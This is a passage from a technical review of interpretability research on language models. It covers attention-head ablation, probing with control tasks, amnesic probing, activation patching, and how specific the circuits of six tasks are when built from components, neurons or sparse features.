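The Llama models lost only about a fifth of their coding scores, while the Qwen models lost over 90%, with the largest falling from 36% to zero. It is unclear how much of this is a loss of coding ability, because even before any removal the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored lower than the 3-billion-parameter one (36.0% against 53.6%). This suggests that the scores also depend on something else, such as the form of the answer. On HumanEval, a second coding test, removing the coding heads lowered the score of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model by only 4.0 points and that of the smallest by 2.0.

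The swearing results come from only 12 prompts, half of which the researchers also used in the search. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing one head (L11H2) eliminated 82% of the swear words, and all four search methods ranked this head first. However, all the prompts ask the model to supply or recommend swear words, and the score is the number it produces. A model that began refusing such requests would therefore score as low as one that had lost the vocabulary. In three of the six models, the standard deviation was at least 25 points, so the result of a search depended heavily on its random seed.

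### Different searches find different heads

The mathematics results are more consistent than these, but only for the most important heads. For GSM8K in Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues compared the heads their method selected with a ranking made by removing each head in turn. With 100 tests, the method found on average one of the top two heads and fewer than two of the top five. With 300 tests, it found between two and three of the top five, and removing the heads it selected lowered the score by 52.4 points, up from 40.6 with 100 tests.

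They attribute the disagreement to the small effects of all but two heads, which make the ranking of the rest close to arbitrary. Prasanna and colleagues explained the unstable results of pruning BERT in much the same way. If this explanation is right, "the five mathematics heads" are two important heads and three that vary with the search.

A single head may also be too small a unit. In all six models, heads belong to groups that share key and value weights and differ only in their queries. The search sometimes picked several heads from one group. For example, three of the five heads it found for Arithmetic in Llama 3.2 1B were L11H13, L11H14 and L11H15. Bair and colleagues suggest that an ability may depend on the shared keys and values, which several heads use in parallel.

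### Heads that many tasks need

The searches also found some of the same heads regardless of the task. Bair and colleagues call these *universal heads* and left them out of the sets described so far. Most are near the end of the first or second layer. The table shows how many points are lost when one of them is removed.

| Head | Model | Mathematics | Code | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1H29 | Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3 | 63.4 | 37.9 |
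| L0H31 | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8 | 47.0 | 13.2 |
| L0H3 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.5 | 43.5 | 5.1 |
| L0H27 | Qwen 2.5 14B | 19.7 | 44.5 | 1.9 |

When L1H29 is removed, the model repeats a sentence of its working over and over, or answers every MBPP problem with the same function for testing whether a number is prime. These failures go beyond wrong answers, so the head seems to support coherent text in general.

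L0H27 is a bigger problem for the modular interpretation because removing it severely damages both mathematics and coding but lowers the general score by only 1.9 points. The same model lost 2.2 points when the researchers removed its five coding heads. If they had measured only coding and the general score, L0H27 would have looked like a coding head, so a small loss on the general benchmarks is weak evidence that mathematics and coding use different heads. A double dissociation, in which removing the mathematics heads spares coding and removing the coding heads spares mathematics, would be much stronger evidence, but the detailed results for each model don't include either test. Li and Subramani made comparisons of this kind for circuits.

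The four general benchmarks also differ from the target tasks in format, because they have the model choose among given answers. GSM8K and MBPP require it to write a long answer, which a single mistake can make wrong. A head that helps the model write accurately at length on any subject could therefore be mistaken for one specific to mathematics or code. This objection is weaker for mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, because Arithmetic is also scored by the probability the model assigns to given answers, and removing the mathematics heads greatly lowered that score.

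Question format clearly mattered in the two smallest Llama models. Bair and colleagues searched for heads behind WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing one head, L0H16, lowered the three WMDP scores by 15 to 40 points and the MMLU score from 60.4% to 24.5%, which is about chance. Scores on GSM8K, Arithmetic and HellaSwag changed by less than half a point. L0H16 more likely helps the model with the layout that WMDP and MMLU share than with biology, since ARC Challenge, which is also multiple-choice, was unaffected. A researcher who tested only the biology questions might have mistaken it for a biology head.

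In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found no single head or small set of heads on which hazardous knowledge depended. Removing the five best candidate heads for biology lowered the score by only 0.5 points. This is a counterexample to their broader suggestion that transformers generally localise their abilities in a few heads.

### Removing heads to improve a task

Removing certain heads can also raise a score, as it did for SmolLM3 in arithmetic. Nguyen and colleagues first removed each head alone and shortlisted the ten whose removal helped most. They then tried all 165 combinations of two or three of these and tested the best set on new examples. The table shows accuracy before and after removal, in per cent.

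| Task | SmolLM3 | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 70.4 → 83.5 | 89.5 → 90.9 | 68.0 → 74.3 |
| BoolQ | 82.6 → 84.9 | 80.2 → 82.4 | 78.7 → 81.3 |
| HellaSwag | 75.8 → 77.1 | 75.0 → 76.7 | 71.6 → 73.8 |
| MBPP | 50.4 → 52.0 | 60.4 → 62.2 | 47.8 → 53.0 |

All 12 scores rose, although some gains are small enough to be chance. SmolLM3, for example, solved only eight more of the 500 MBPP problems. Its gain of 13.1 points on Arithmetic is much less likely to be chance. These results show that some heads interfere with a task, but not what the heads do or whether removing them harms other tasks.

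*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar gains in predicting string literals and end-of-line tokens with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Removing a few heads with extreme importance scores raised accuracy, but performance collapsed after 100 to 400 heads were removed, depending on the task and model. The paper suggests that the early gains come from ending competition between circuits, though it offers this only as a belief.

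### How training could produce a harmful head

The simplified attention model in Nguyen and colleagues' proof shows how training can create such a head. It learns two tasks equally often. U, V and W are each +1 or −1 at random, and a, b and c are positive constants:

- In task A, the input is (U, V, 0) and the right answer is bV.
- In task B, the input is (U, 0, W) and the right answer is aU + cW.

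The two tasks conflict over U, which task A should ignore and task B needs. The model has three attention heads, and all of them can read every feature. Its prediction for an input (x₀, x₁, x₂) simplifies to w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where each coefficient is a sum over the heads:

$$w_j = \sum_{h=1}^{3} o_{hj}\,v_{hj}\tanh(q_{hj}k_{hj})$$

The letters q, k, v and o stand for head h's query, key, value and output weights for feature j. The average squared errors on the two tasks are

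$$R_A = w_0^2 + (w_1 - b)^2, \qquad R_B = (w_0 - a)^2 + (w_2 - c)^2$$

The model can set w₁ = b and w₂ = c without conflict. But task A needs w₀ = 0 and task B needs w₀ = a, so training settles on w₀ = a/2, which leaves an error of a²/4 on each task.

Training puts nearly all of w₀ in one head, even though the errors depend only on the total and would be the same however the heads divided it. The weights start very small, so tanh(qk) is close to qk and a head's contribution is roughly the product of four small numbers. Each number grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other three, so a head with a slight lead grows faster and faster. Once it has brought w₀ to a/2, no error remains to drive growth in the other heads. The same happens for V and W. The random starting weights determine which head ends up with each feature, and every head is equally likely to get it.

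The head that carries U has a (2/3)², or 4/9, probability of carrying neither V nor W. In that case, deleting the head removes the conflicting feature and almost nothing else. With a = 2, both tasks start with an error of 1. Deleting the head changes w₀ from 1 to 0, which lowers task A's error to 0 and raises task B's to 4. Task A improves even though training had worked as intended and found the best compromise for the two tasks together.

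The model supplies U, V and W as separate features that do not interact, so the proof covers only how training assigns existing features to heads. The conflict also arises because the model must use one coefficient for U in both tasks. The last entry of the input identifies the task, since it is zero only in task A, but the model cannot use this to change that coefficient. The function-vector experiments show that a real transformer can adjust its processing to the context, so it might avoid the conflict by processing the two tasks differently. Nguyen and colleagues present their theory as one possible mechanism and do not claim that it explains the gains in SmolLM3 or the other language models.

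## Probing single heads and moving their activity between prompts

Ablation can show that a task depends on a head, but not what information the head carries. To find out, researchers often train a probe on the head's output. If the probe can tell addition prompts from subtraction prompts, the output contains information about the operation. However, every head reads from the same residual stream, so many heads may contain the same information, and the model may not use it in any of them. A more demanding test is to move the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt and check whether the model adds instead.

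### Choosing heads by what a probe can read

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used probes to decide which heads to alter. They ran the language model LLaMA-7B on 5,918 pairs of questions and answers, some true and some false, from a test of common misconceptions called TruthfulQA. For each head, they recorded the output x at the last token and trained a separate probe:

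$$p(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\langle\theta, x\rangle)$$

Here θ is a vector of learned weights and p(x) is the estimated probability that the answer is true. Probes on many heads did no better than chance (50%), while the best reached 83.3%. A probe on all the heads together reached only 84.4%, so the heads probably duplicate much of this information.

Li and colleagues then shifted the outputs of the 48 heads with the most accurate probes towards the average for true answers while the model was generating text. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, a combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. In LLaMA-7B, the score rose from 30.5% to 42.3%, compared with 35.4% when they shifted every head and 31.2% when they used a random direction.

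Probe accuracy was therefore a useful guide, although the researchers did not compare their 48 heads with 48 random ones. Shifting the heads along θ, the direction the probes had learned, raised the score only to 34.8%. The direction that best separates true answers from false ones was not the best for changing what the model writes.

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) did use random heads as a control, and it selected its target heads without training a probe. It ranked heads in Mistral 7B by how much of the variation in each head's output could be reconstructed from the model's own output vectors for country names. Reversing the sign of the top eight heads' outputs (0.8% of all heads) noticeably lowered scores on trivia questions whose answer is a country. Scores on other questions fell more gradually, and reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant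 effect. These intervention results, rather than the ranking, are evidence that the selected heads are partly specific to country questions.

### Control tasks

A probe can score well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. Suppose a probe labels words with one of 45 parts of speech. For the *control task*, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might count as an adverb wherever it occurs. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. (Quirke's selectivity score for ablations is a different measure.)

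They tested this on ELMo, a language model that predates BERT and is not a transformer. A probe with a hidden layer labelled 97.3% of words correctly on the real task, but also got 92.8% of the random labels right, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, though even they can memorise a great deal.

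Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5% on random labels, although other tests in the same paper ranked it as the most selective. Random labels follow the identity of the word, which a model's activations contain, so some activations make the labels easier to memorise than others. The control also has to match the shortcut the researcher suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the suspected shortcut was an activation's position in the model's written reasoning, so one control gives all activations at a position the same random label.

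### Removing the information a probe reads

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, deleted information from BERT's activations to test whether the model uses it, which control tasks do not test. They trained a linear probe on the final activations, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated the process until no new probe could beat guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The intact model predicted about 94% of words correctly, which was high because the words were visible in its input.

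| Information removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Most common label (%) | Words correct after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
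| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Probes identified phrase boundaries accurately, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the information in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was not correlated with how much removal hurt performance.

The largest drops in the table are less reliable. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. For the 45 parts of speech, the original method removed 765 directions in their replication, from vectors with only 768 entries, and removing 765 random directions lowered accuracy even more. A more precise method, which removes one direction per label, lowered accuracy to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. BERT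 does seem to use parts of speech, but the original method overestimated how much. The phrase-boundary result does not have this problem, because Elazar and colleagues removed at most 36 directions.

Later experiments found similar mismatches in other settings. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits activations into features and compares those that only the probe uses with those that also influence the model's output. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. Activations can also matter when a probe reads little from them. In an image model that counts objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that patching middle-layer activations could change the answer even though they contained only weak traces of the count.

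### Screening and probing heads in three models

Quirke tested attention heads by ablating them, probing them, restoring a head's output in the same prompt, and moving it to a different prompt. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Five families of prompts involved computation, covering arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times, and a sixth contained factual questions. Each family had 25 prompts, and the computation families included opposites such as adding and subtracting hours.

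The ablation screen, adapted from Bair and colleagues, set each head's output to zero and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer. Quirke ranked heads by the damage to one family minus the largest damage to any other, and kept the top five. The five heads were cleanly selective in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and family. Ablating two other sets also caused broader damage, and the remaining three sets failed the test.

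"Cleanly selective" is a loose label. It includes Llama's date heads, whose removal reduced performance by 1.206 nats on dates and 0.721 on another family, but not Mistral's digit heads, for which the corresponding figures were 0.543 and 0.240. Whether heads appear selective can also depend on the measure. Removing Qwen's five arithmetic heads reduced performance by 0.364 nats on arithmetic and at most 0.051 elsewhere. But when Quirke had the model generate answers to a larger set of prompts, removing the same heads turned 10.0% of arithmetic answers from right to wrong, compared with 17.5% in the worst-affected other family. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports something similar for a copying task. Removing any of five selected heads had a larger effect than removing random heads, but the heads' specificity to the task was not robust.

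The screen also penalises heads that several kinds of calculation share. L16H21 and L15H13, which fetch the operands for arithmetic in Llama 3 8B, are missing from Llama's arithmetic set. L16H21 instead ranks first for clock times, and L15H13 ranks fifth for dates. Removing L15H13 worsens predictions by 0.787 nats on dates, but also by about 0.72 on some other family. The sets of heads are therefore separate partly because of the scoring rule.

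Quirke then trained probes that assign a prompt to the family whose average activation is closest. Using the combined outputs of a five-head set, the probes identified the family with an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.93, compared with about 0.17 for guessing among six. However, random heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well, so the results are no evidence that the task information is specific to the selected heads. Identifying the family is also different from identifying the operation. A probe using the combined outputs of Mistral's five comparison heads identified the family with an accuracy of 0.91. But a probe using only the leading head, L8H1, identified the type of comparison, such as largest or smallest, just 4% of the time.

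### Restoring a head's output and moving it to another prompt

For the third test, Quirke removed a head throughout a prompt and its answer, then put back its original output at only some of the positions. The score is the share of the damage that this repairs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{damage from ablation} - \text{damage left after restoration}}{\text{damage from ablation}}$$

Some heads mattered almost only while the model was producing its answer. Restoring the activity of L23H12, Qwen's main arithmetic head, repaired all the damage when done at the answer positions and 2% when done at the prompt positions. Other heads mattered mostly at the prompt positions, which made them better candidates for carrying a signal that selects the operation.

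The fourth test looks for such a signal. Suppose the source prompt asks for the time 3 hours after 4:00 and the target prompt asks for 3 hours before 4:00. If a head's output carries the instruction to add, copying it from the source to the target should move the model's answer from 1:00 towards 7:00.

Qwen's clock-time heads looked promising. Removing all five lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop for any other family was 0.486 nats. For the leading head, L0H0, restoring its output at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, compared with only 6% at the answer positions.

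Quirke then moved L0H0's output from time-addition prompts to time-subtraction prompts. This raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209 nats, but the rise was 1.338 nats in a control where the source and target prompts required the same operation. Impossible answers in the right format also became more likely. The patch was therefore carrying over the source prompt's general content, not the operation. This is perhaps unsurprising, because a head in the first layer can read only the tokens' starting vectors.

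Other heads whose damage could be repaired from the prompt positions did no better:

| Model and family | Head | Damage repaired from prompt positions | Change in source answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparison | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | L8H1 | 0.95 | +0.126 |

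Only the last head shifted the score noticeably in the right direction, and a control with the same type of comparison had a similar effect. Moving the activity of all five of Mistral's comparison heads changed the model's top answer on 9.9% of prompts, but a control in which the source and target had the same answer disrupted the model just as much.

These results show that restoring a head's original output can repair the model's completion of one prompt, even when that output contains no instruction that works in another.

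### Whether the transfer test could have detected an operation

Quirke ran two positive controls, because a failed transfer means little if the method could never succeed. One used function vectors, which can carry a task into a new prompt. Adding a function vector to Qwen's residual stream raised success on comparison prompts from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt didn't state the task. When the prompt asked for the opposite task, success stayed at zero. The head experiments were closer to this harder case, because their target prompts already specified an operation.

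The other control tested whether an added vector can override an explicit instruction. Quirke trained a small two-layer transformer with three different random seeds to add and subtract single digits and give the last digit of the result. All three versions learned the task perfectly, but only one formed a compact signal for the operation in its residual stream. In that version, adding the signal for the other operation raised the rate of switched answers from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest control.

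Both successes involved directions in the residual stream, not the outputs of individual heads. No one has yet used this test to detect a portable operation in a head of a full-sized model, so the negative results are weaker than they first appear. The signal could be spread over many heads, or lie in MLP blocks, which the main experiments did not test.

Quirke tested the residual stream in Qwen on calculations such as (a + b) × c and (a − b) × c. A probe easily told the inner addition from the inner subtraction. But adding the direction that separated them never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way, which puts the true success rate below about 11% with 95% confidence. A second form, (a ± b) + c, gave the same result. In the multiplication form, the added vector barely affected the output one way, so that half of the result is weak evidence.

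Quirke does not claim that language models lack portable operations. The full transfer test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and computation family, used fixed prompt templates, and included no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

### Content-sensitive and abstraction-sensitive heads

A head labeled on the basis of patching can also matter less than its label suggests. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked people and language models 433 questions about everyday situations. In one, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is where the painting is now. The painting is still to the north, but people and models often get this wrong. Both do better when a distant city replaces the painting.

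To label heads, the researchers patched in activations from altered versions of each question. Some versions changed the relation, such as from north to south, and with it the correct answer. Others changed only incidental content, such as replacing the painting with a vase. The researchers called a head *abstraction-sensitive* if changing the relation affected the model's output more through that head, and *content-sensitive* if changing the content did.

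Probes on both kinds of head helped predict people's accuracy on each question, but those on content-sensitive heads predicted it better. The difference was greater under ablation. In Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers best matched people's, removing content-sensitive heads lowered the correlation with human accuracy by about 0.2 more than removing abstraction-sensitive or random heads. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the model's human-like answers depend on matching specific content, even though the model also represents abstract relations.

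This is good evidence that readable abstract information need not drive a given behaviour, but the behaviour here is resemblance to people, including their mistakes, rather than the ability to answer correctly. Results for accuracy were less consistent. On average across 15 models, removing content-sensitive heads lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, but in Gemma 4 12B it seems to have lowered it less.

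Depth could also explain part of the difference. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where removing a head disturbs everything after it, and the researchers did not match their random heads by layer. Matching them would give a better estimate of how much the type of information matters.

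## Comparing the circuits of six tasks

Most of the experiments described so far look for the heads behind a single task. Li and Subramani instead built circuits for six tasks by the same procedure, with MLP blocks included. For each task, they compared the damage from removing its own circuit with the damage from removing the other tasks' circuits. They did this once with whole components as the units and once with single neurons, and got nearly opposite results.

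### Building a circuit for each task

The six tasks are:

- adding two-digit numbers
- Boolean logic, such as evaluating "true and (false or true)"
- indirect object identification, the name task from GPT-2
- CopyColors, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in a short passage
- ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, two sets of multiple-choice science questions

Li and Subramani tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, along with Qwen3 4B. For each task, they paired 1,000 prompts with corrupted versions that have a different answer. They replaced one sum with another, swapped the two names, or reordered the options so that a different letter was correct. Reordering doesn't change the science in an ARC question, so the ARC circuits probably consist more of parts that track the correct letter than of parts that recall science.

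The researchers scored every unit with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP (relevance patching). EAP-IG is attribution patching with the gradient averaged over five points. RelP needs only one gradient, but computes it through a simplified copy of the model in which, for example, attention weights are constants. *RelP* (2025) reports that relevance patching approximates activation patching better than plain attribution patching does, particularly for MLP outputs.

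The circuit C_i for a single prompt is the top 10% of units by score. The task circuit S contains every unit that appears in at least half of the prompts' circuits. Li and Subramani also varied both thresholds.

They chose neurons as the finer unit partly because of a result in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). On a test of subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons selected with RelP reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly.

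### Measuring consistency and specificity

*Consistency* means that a task uses mostly the same units from one prompt to the next. Li and Subramani measure it by *reuse*, the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If each prompt's circuit has 70 components and 63 of them are in the task circuit, reuse is 90%.

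Their necessity score compares removing the task circuit with removing a random set of the same size and mix. Specificity needs the other tasks' circuits as well. Writing Δ_A^B for the fall in accuracy on task A, in percentage points, after removing task B's circuit, the specificity gap for task A is

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

A gap of zero means that removing a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task no more than removing another task's circuit does. The table gives the median reuse over models and tasks, and averages for the other measures. The last column shows results when outputs are replaced with their averages instead of zeros.

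| Units and method | Reuse (%) | Necessity | Specificity gap (points) | Gap with mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6 | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4 | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5 | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Component circuits are consistent across prompts but barely specific to a task. Neuron circuits are task-specific, though they share few neurons between prompts. Even the 5.4-point gap comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models, it was between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

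### What the component circuits contain

The make-up of the component circuits explains much of this result. In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition contains 29 of the model's 672 heads and all 28 of its MLP blocks. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits on average. Each of these models has only 26 MLP blocks, so two circuits that each contain 23 of them must share at least 20, which would give an overlap of at least 0.77 whatever the tasks were. The measured overlap between two tasks' circuits in these models ranged from 0.62 to 1.00.

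This also weakens the necessity score. The random control is meant to contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, but when the circuit includes all 28, none are left for the control. Part of the 0.56 therefore probably reflects how badly a transformer works without its MLP blocks.

High reuse is not necessarily a sign of a task mechanism either, because the same components can keep ranking highly before a model has learned the task. Li and Subramani followed a smaller model, OLMo 2 1B, through its training, counting only components that ranked highly on at least 95% of prompts. Reuse peaked at 44% to 67%, depending on the task, in the first 32 billion tokens, when the model was still near chance on most of the tasks, and later declined.

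In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components are in all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them are MLP blocks. The other three are heads, whose attention Li and Subramani examined on 16 prompts per task:

- L4H10 gives 76% of its attention to the token that marks the beginning of the text, a common way for a head to do very little.
- L15H18 gives 74% to the body of the prompt, including 34% to the digits in addition and 47% to the names in the name task.
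- L9H21 divides its attention between the two, and attends to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions more than about 90% of heads do.

These patterns suggest general-purpose roles, but the researchers did not test them by removing the heads one at a time, and the roles of the 14 MLP blocks remain unexplained. None of the three heads is among the universal heads that Bair and colleagues found by ablation in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Those universal heads are all in the first two layers. The heads with high attribution scores in every task may differ from the heads whose removal severely damages performance on every task.

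### Addition as an exception

Circuits that share most of their components may still have a few task-specific ones, so Li and Subramani divided each pair of circuits into the components they share and those exclusive to either task. They kept only components that appeared in every prompt's circuit. Removing the shared components did the most damage to every task except addition. Removing a task's exclusive components generally harmed the other tasks at least as much as that task. But removing those exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

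Some of addition's exclusive components are probably MLP blocks. With the usual threshold, the other tasks' circuits in Llama 3.2 3B contain roughly 16 to 21 MLP blocks, so each lacks at least seven of the MLP blocks in addition's circuit. This would fit Nikankin and colleagues' finding that neurons in the MLP blocks calculate the answer after attention heads have retrieved the numbers.

The circuit for addition was also specific in most models when it contained only the top 1% of components. In Llama 3.2 3B, the top 1% is two heads and four MLP blocks. So a component circuit can be specific if it is small enough, at least for addition.

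### The small recurring core of neurons

Changing the unit from components to neurons also changes how much of the model is removed. The component circuit for addition in Llama 3.2 3B includes all 229,376 of the model's MLP neurons, while the neuron circuit includes about 900, or 0.4%. Smaller circuits might be more specific simply because removing them leaves more of the model intact. Size does matter, since the neuron gaps fell to 18.1 and 14.8 points when each prompt's circuit included the top 30% of neurons.

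However, size cannot be the whole explanation. In Gemma 2 2B, the ARC Challenge circuit has about 170 neurons, while the other five tasks' circuits average about 2,600. Removing those 170 neurons still reduced the model's accuracy on ARC Challenge by at least 55%, whereas removing one of the other circuits reduced it by no more than 31% on average. That average includes the circuit for ARC Easy, a nearly identical task, so the comparison probably understates how specific the 170 neurons are to this kind of question.

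The name task is an exception, because removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Either the neurons that recur across its prompts do not determine the name, or other parts of the model can replace them.

The 4% reuse figure depends on how many neurons each prompt's circuit contains, so it does not by itself mean that neuron circuits are almost random. The top 10% in Llama 3.2 3B is about 23,000 neurons, over a hundred times as many as Arora and colleagues needed for subject–verb agreement. Most of these may matter little, and they need not be the same each time. The few that recur can be essential, and removing about 850 of them from Gemma 2 2B eliminated the model's ability to add. Some tasks therefore have a small, stable and fairly specific core of neurons, along with many others that vary from prompt to prompt. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*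 (2026) also reports selective sets of neurons, for broader domains such as language.

### How far the circuits depend on the method

The two attribution methods often disagree about which units matter. Their scores for components on the same prompt have an average rank correlation of 0.36, and their circuits for the same task overlap by only 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks overlap by 0.56, so the choice of method changes a component circuit more than the choice of task does.

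Other researchers have found similar instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that EAP-IG finds significantly different circuits when given new prompts from the same distribution, and proposes a more stable alternative. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) shows that importance scores in GPT-2 small vary from prompt to prompt even when causal effects are measured exactly. Averaging these scores over a limited dataset and then applying a cutoff can turn small differences into different circuits. The circuits that Rai and colleagues found for variants of a single task had average overlaps of only 0.30 to 0.66.

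Low overlap also doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence in five models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with only one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the token groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers that used different components for two rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

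This is a good reason to give Li and Subramani's ablations more weight than their overlaps. The ablations show the same contrast between components and neurons under both methods, even though the methods select largely different units.

### Circuits made of sparse features

A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so it may not be the right unit either. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network trained to express an activation as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Li and Subramani repeated their analysis on Gemma 2 2B with one autoencoder per layer and 425,984 features in total.

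Features gave results close to those for neurons. The average specificity gap was 28.3% of a task's original accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of that difference came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The main advantage of features was that their circuits were smaller, with 226 features on average, about a tenth as many units as a neuron circuit.

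In the name task, the researchers removed the 256 features that appeared in at least half of the prompts, and accuracy stayed at 100%. But when they removed each prompt's own top 10% of features, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while those that select the name differ between prompts. Requiring the circuit to be consistent across prompts therefore excludes the features that select the name, which it was supposed to capture.

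The autoencoders left between 6% and 53% of the variation in the activations unexplained, depending on the layer. The researchers kept this unexplained part in place during ablation, so removing a feature may not have removed all of the corresponding information.

### Why five heads can still be selective

Li and Subramani's result seems to contradict Bair and colleagues' finding that a few heads selectively support mathematics. Both studies tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B. When Bair and colleagues removed five heads, the model's performance fell far more on mathematics than on general benchmarks. Li and Subramani, however, report an average specificity gap of 0.2 points for the component circuits they found in this model with EAP-IG.

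The two studies removed very different sets of components. Li and Subramani's circuit for addition in this model consists of 32 heads and all 28 MLP blocks. The other tasks' circuits contain roughly 17 to 22 MLP blocks each, so removing any of these circuits is likely to ruin addition as well. Once accuracy has fallen to its minimum, the gap is close to zero whether or not some heads in the addition circuit are specific to addition.

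The studies also compared different quantities. Bair and colleagues, like Quirke, compare how much removing one set of heads damages different tasks, which does not show that removing heads chosen for another task would spare mathematics. The specificity gap compares how much removing different sets of heads damages one task, so it does not show that removing the addition circuit harms other tasks as much as it harms addition.

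Size and composition probably matter more than the direction of comparison. Li and Subramani's test of exclusive components compares damage across tasks, as Bair and colleagues do, yet only addition passed. Addition is the closest of the six tasks to Bair and colleagues' mathematics problems. The two studies therefore agree that arithmetic depends on some components that other tasks need much less, but they give less reason to expect the same of other abilities.

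### Possible reasons for the overlap

Li and Subramani suggest that MLP blocks serve as shared infrastructure, for example by storing knowledge or converting tokens into a form that later layers can use. The composition of the circuits supports this only weakly. One MLP block in Llama 3.2 3B contains 8,192 neurons, so two tasks could both need a block without using the same part of it.

Another possibility is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that unrelated features share a component. The neuron results favour a simpler version of this idea, in which an MLP block may contain several fairly specific sets of neurons. Neuron circuits for different tasks lie within largely the same blocks but hardly overlap, except for those of the two ARC tasks. If superposition within single neurons were the main obstacle, the autoencoder features should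 have been clearly more specific than neurons. They were not, although better autoencoders might find more specific features.

The researchers also suggest that sharing may be useful, because a model that can apply the same retrieval operation in many contexts should generalise better, but they did not test whether it does. Their results challenge the use of overlap alone as evidence of a shared operation, since even addition and science questions share most of their components. This objection applies less to Merullo and colleagues, who included only heads in their circuits, so MLP blocks cannot account for the heads shared by the name and colour tasks. They also found that when they corrected the attention of the inhibition heads, which are not part of the colour circuit, the shared mover heads responded as expected from the name circuit.

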